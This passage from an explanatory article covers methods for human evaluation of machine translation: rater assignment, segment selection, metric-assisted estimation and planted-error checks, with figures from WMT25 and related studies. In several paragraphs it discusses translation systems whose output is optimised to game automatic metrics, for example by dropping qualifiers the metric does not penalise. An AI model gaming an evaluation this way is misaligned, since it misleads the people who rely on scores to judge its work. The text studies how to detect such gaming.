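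The clearest result was the benefit of having one rater judge all versions of a document. In English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of a repeatable ranking compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. This balances out differences in raters' general strictness, but not a rater's dislike of a particular kind of text.

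Dividing the work equally among raters made rankings more stable in English–German, but concentrating it on fewer raters made them more stable in English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this difference to an unusual pattern in the English–Chinese data, where raters agreed closely on the overall ranking of systems (average Kendall correlation of 0.85) but only weakly on individual documents (0.29). They still recommend equal shares, along with training and clear guidelines to reduce differences between raters.

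They also weakly recommend standardising each rater's scores, as Graham and colleagues did for crowd ratings. This helped most when the work was divided unevenly or different people rated the versions of a document. When the same rater judges both versions, subtracting that rater's mean doesn't change the difference between them, but dividing by the standard deviation gives less weight to raters whose scores vary widely. Some of these raters may be harsh, but others may be finding serious errors that their colleagues miss. The researchers also tried giving more weight to raters who mark more errors, but this helped less consistently.

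For a fixed number of ratings, one rating per translation on more documents produced more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many. To see why, suppose the variance of 16 in the earlier example consists of 10 from real differences between segments and 6 from rater noise. With one rating per translation on 400 segments, the smallest detectable difference is 0.56 points. With two ratings per translation, the same number of ratings covers only 200 segments. Averaging halves the rater noise to 3, but the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.71 points because there are fewer segments.

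Kocmi and colleagues had annotators rate each ESA segment twice at WMT25, partly to measure agreement. A second rater can also find errors that the first missed. Pooling the two raters' marks increases the expected measured loss, while averaging their scores does not. If each rater independently finds half of the errors, together they find three-quarters, and the measured loss is 1.5 times as large. That could justify the cost of a second rating if pooling doesn't add too many doubtful marks.

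Like high agreement, repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable method could produce a less accurate ranking.

### Choosing which segments to rate

Researchers can also save money by choosing segments that are likely to reveal differences between systems. WMT25 did this in two stages. For news, speech and social media texts, Kocmi and colleagues first used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. They kept the documents it rated most difficult and removed garbled ones after checking by hand. Once the systems had translated the test set, the organisers selected half of it for human evaluation with ESA, choosing the sources whose translations differed most from each other on chrF.

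In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) compared several selection rules on WMT 2023 data. They measured how well the human ranking on a selected subset matched the human ranking on all segments. The table shows how much data each rule needed to do as well as random selection, so lower is better. In the last column, a model predicted each segment's usefulness from its source text.

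| Preferred segments | With translations available | With source text only |
|---|---|---|
| A metric ranks the systems as it does overall | 71% | 90% |
| The translations differ from each other | 77% | 79% |
| Metric scores vary between systems | 81% | 97% |
| Metric scores are low on average | 85% | 107% |

Zouhar and colleagues advise against the last rule. Segments with low metric scores take longer to annotate, and the rule can put a system at a disadvantage if its own translations helped determine which texts count as difficult.

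These savings apply to ordinary rankings of WMT systems and may not hold for metric-gamed output. A metric may give similar scores to versions of a segment with and without the word "almost". A rule that selects segments where the metric's scores vary would then leave that segment out. The rule in the first row could also distort the sample. If a system leads the metric's overall ranking because it exploits the metric, the rule favours segments where that system also leads and drops those where the metric penalised its mistakes.

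chrF doesn't share the training data of learned metrics, but using it to measure diversity has its own blind spot. Two 100-word paragraphs that differ only in "almost" look nearly identical to it. A source that most systems translate in similar words could therefore end up in the discarded half, even if some translations drop a qualifier. Difficulty sampling is safer in this respect because the systems' output can't influence the choice of texts. However, the model behind it may underestimate texts that lead to errors people rarely notice.

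Any of these rules can also distort the estimated size of a loss, because the selected segments don't represent the whole test set. Researchers can correct for this by rating a random sample of the remaining segments and weighting each group's results by its share of the test set. When comparing two versions from one system, they can skip segments where the two are identical, as long as they count those segments as zero difference.

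Gao and colleagues offer a way to use a metric without letting it choose the segments. People rate a random sample, while the metric scores those segments and many others. The researchers then combine the results:

estimated difference = human difference on rated segments + λ × (metric difference on unrated segments − metric difference on rated segments)

The weight λ depends on how closely the metric's differences follow the human ones. If the metric overrates the selected translations by 4 points on average, those 4 points appear in both metric terms and cancel out, so the bias doesn't distort the estimate. Errors that human raters miss still distort it. By contrast, using the language-model judge GEMBA alone produced supposed 95% confidence intervals that contained the human result only about 30% of the time.

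When many segments are unrated, the proportion of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9%, and 0.63 saves about 40%. The saving may be small for metric-gamed output, because the metric's score differences partly reflect its own mistakes. The researchers found that the standard test for this method can produce too many false positives in small samples, and they provide an alternative based on random permutations.

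### Planting errors to test detection

These calculations don't measure how many errors annotators overlook. Researchers can estimate this by planting errors in translations and counting how many annotators find. If annotators find 60% of the planted errors and measure a loss of 0.18 points, the true loss might be about 0.30 points. This correction assumes that the planted errors are as easy to notice as the real ones.

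Campaigns have mainly used planted errors as attention checks. In the AI-assisted ESA study, Zouhar and colleagues included 12 checks for every 100 segments and showed annotators both the damaged translation and the original. The overall pass rate was only 65% for ordinary ESA and 69% with AI assistance, even though the planted errors were random words.

WMT25 dropped these attention checks. Kocmi and colleagues give their cost and low reliability as reasons, citing Zouhar and colleagues. A dozen checks are a poor test of one annotator because chance affects the score so much. Someone who finds 65% of planted errors on average will usually find anywhere from 5 to 11 out of 12. The organisers instead gave every annotator for a language pair the same control task, so that they could compare annotators' strictness and consistency. But a control task without known errors can't reveal errors that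 every annotator missed. *In the Blind* mentions a separate pool of attention checks in the WMT 2026 data, so the checks have since returned.

Planted errors are more useful for measuring a whole group's detection rate. About 350 of them, spread across annotators and texts, are enough to estimate a rate near 65% to within 5 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the errors under study, and annotators should see them in the same display as the other translations, because errors are easier to find with the original alongside.

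Language models can now plant realistic errors cheaply. For *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing metrics, GPT-4o added major errors (additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated passages) to human translations from English into nine languages. Native speakers then checked whether each error was valid. For omissions, they kept 188 to 200 of at most 204 candidates per language. In the six languages with two reviewers, the reviewers agreed on 96% to 98% of cases. They were checking errors that the model had already labelled, so their agreement doesn't show how many such errors people would find unaided.

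Planted errors may still be easier to find than errors that survive optimisation. Omissions are planted whether or not the metric penalises them, but optimisation favours those it doesn't penalise, and the people whose ratings trained the metric may often have missed these too. A high detection rate for ordinary planted errors could therefore make an evaluation seem more sensitive to metric gaming than it is.

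Researchers could make the test harder by planting many errors and keeping only those that barely lower the metric's score. They could also reuse real errors that experts have confirmed in selected translations, though this would leave out any errors the experts missed. One such confirmed error, from Google's study, is the seller's invented claim about stock.
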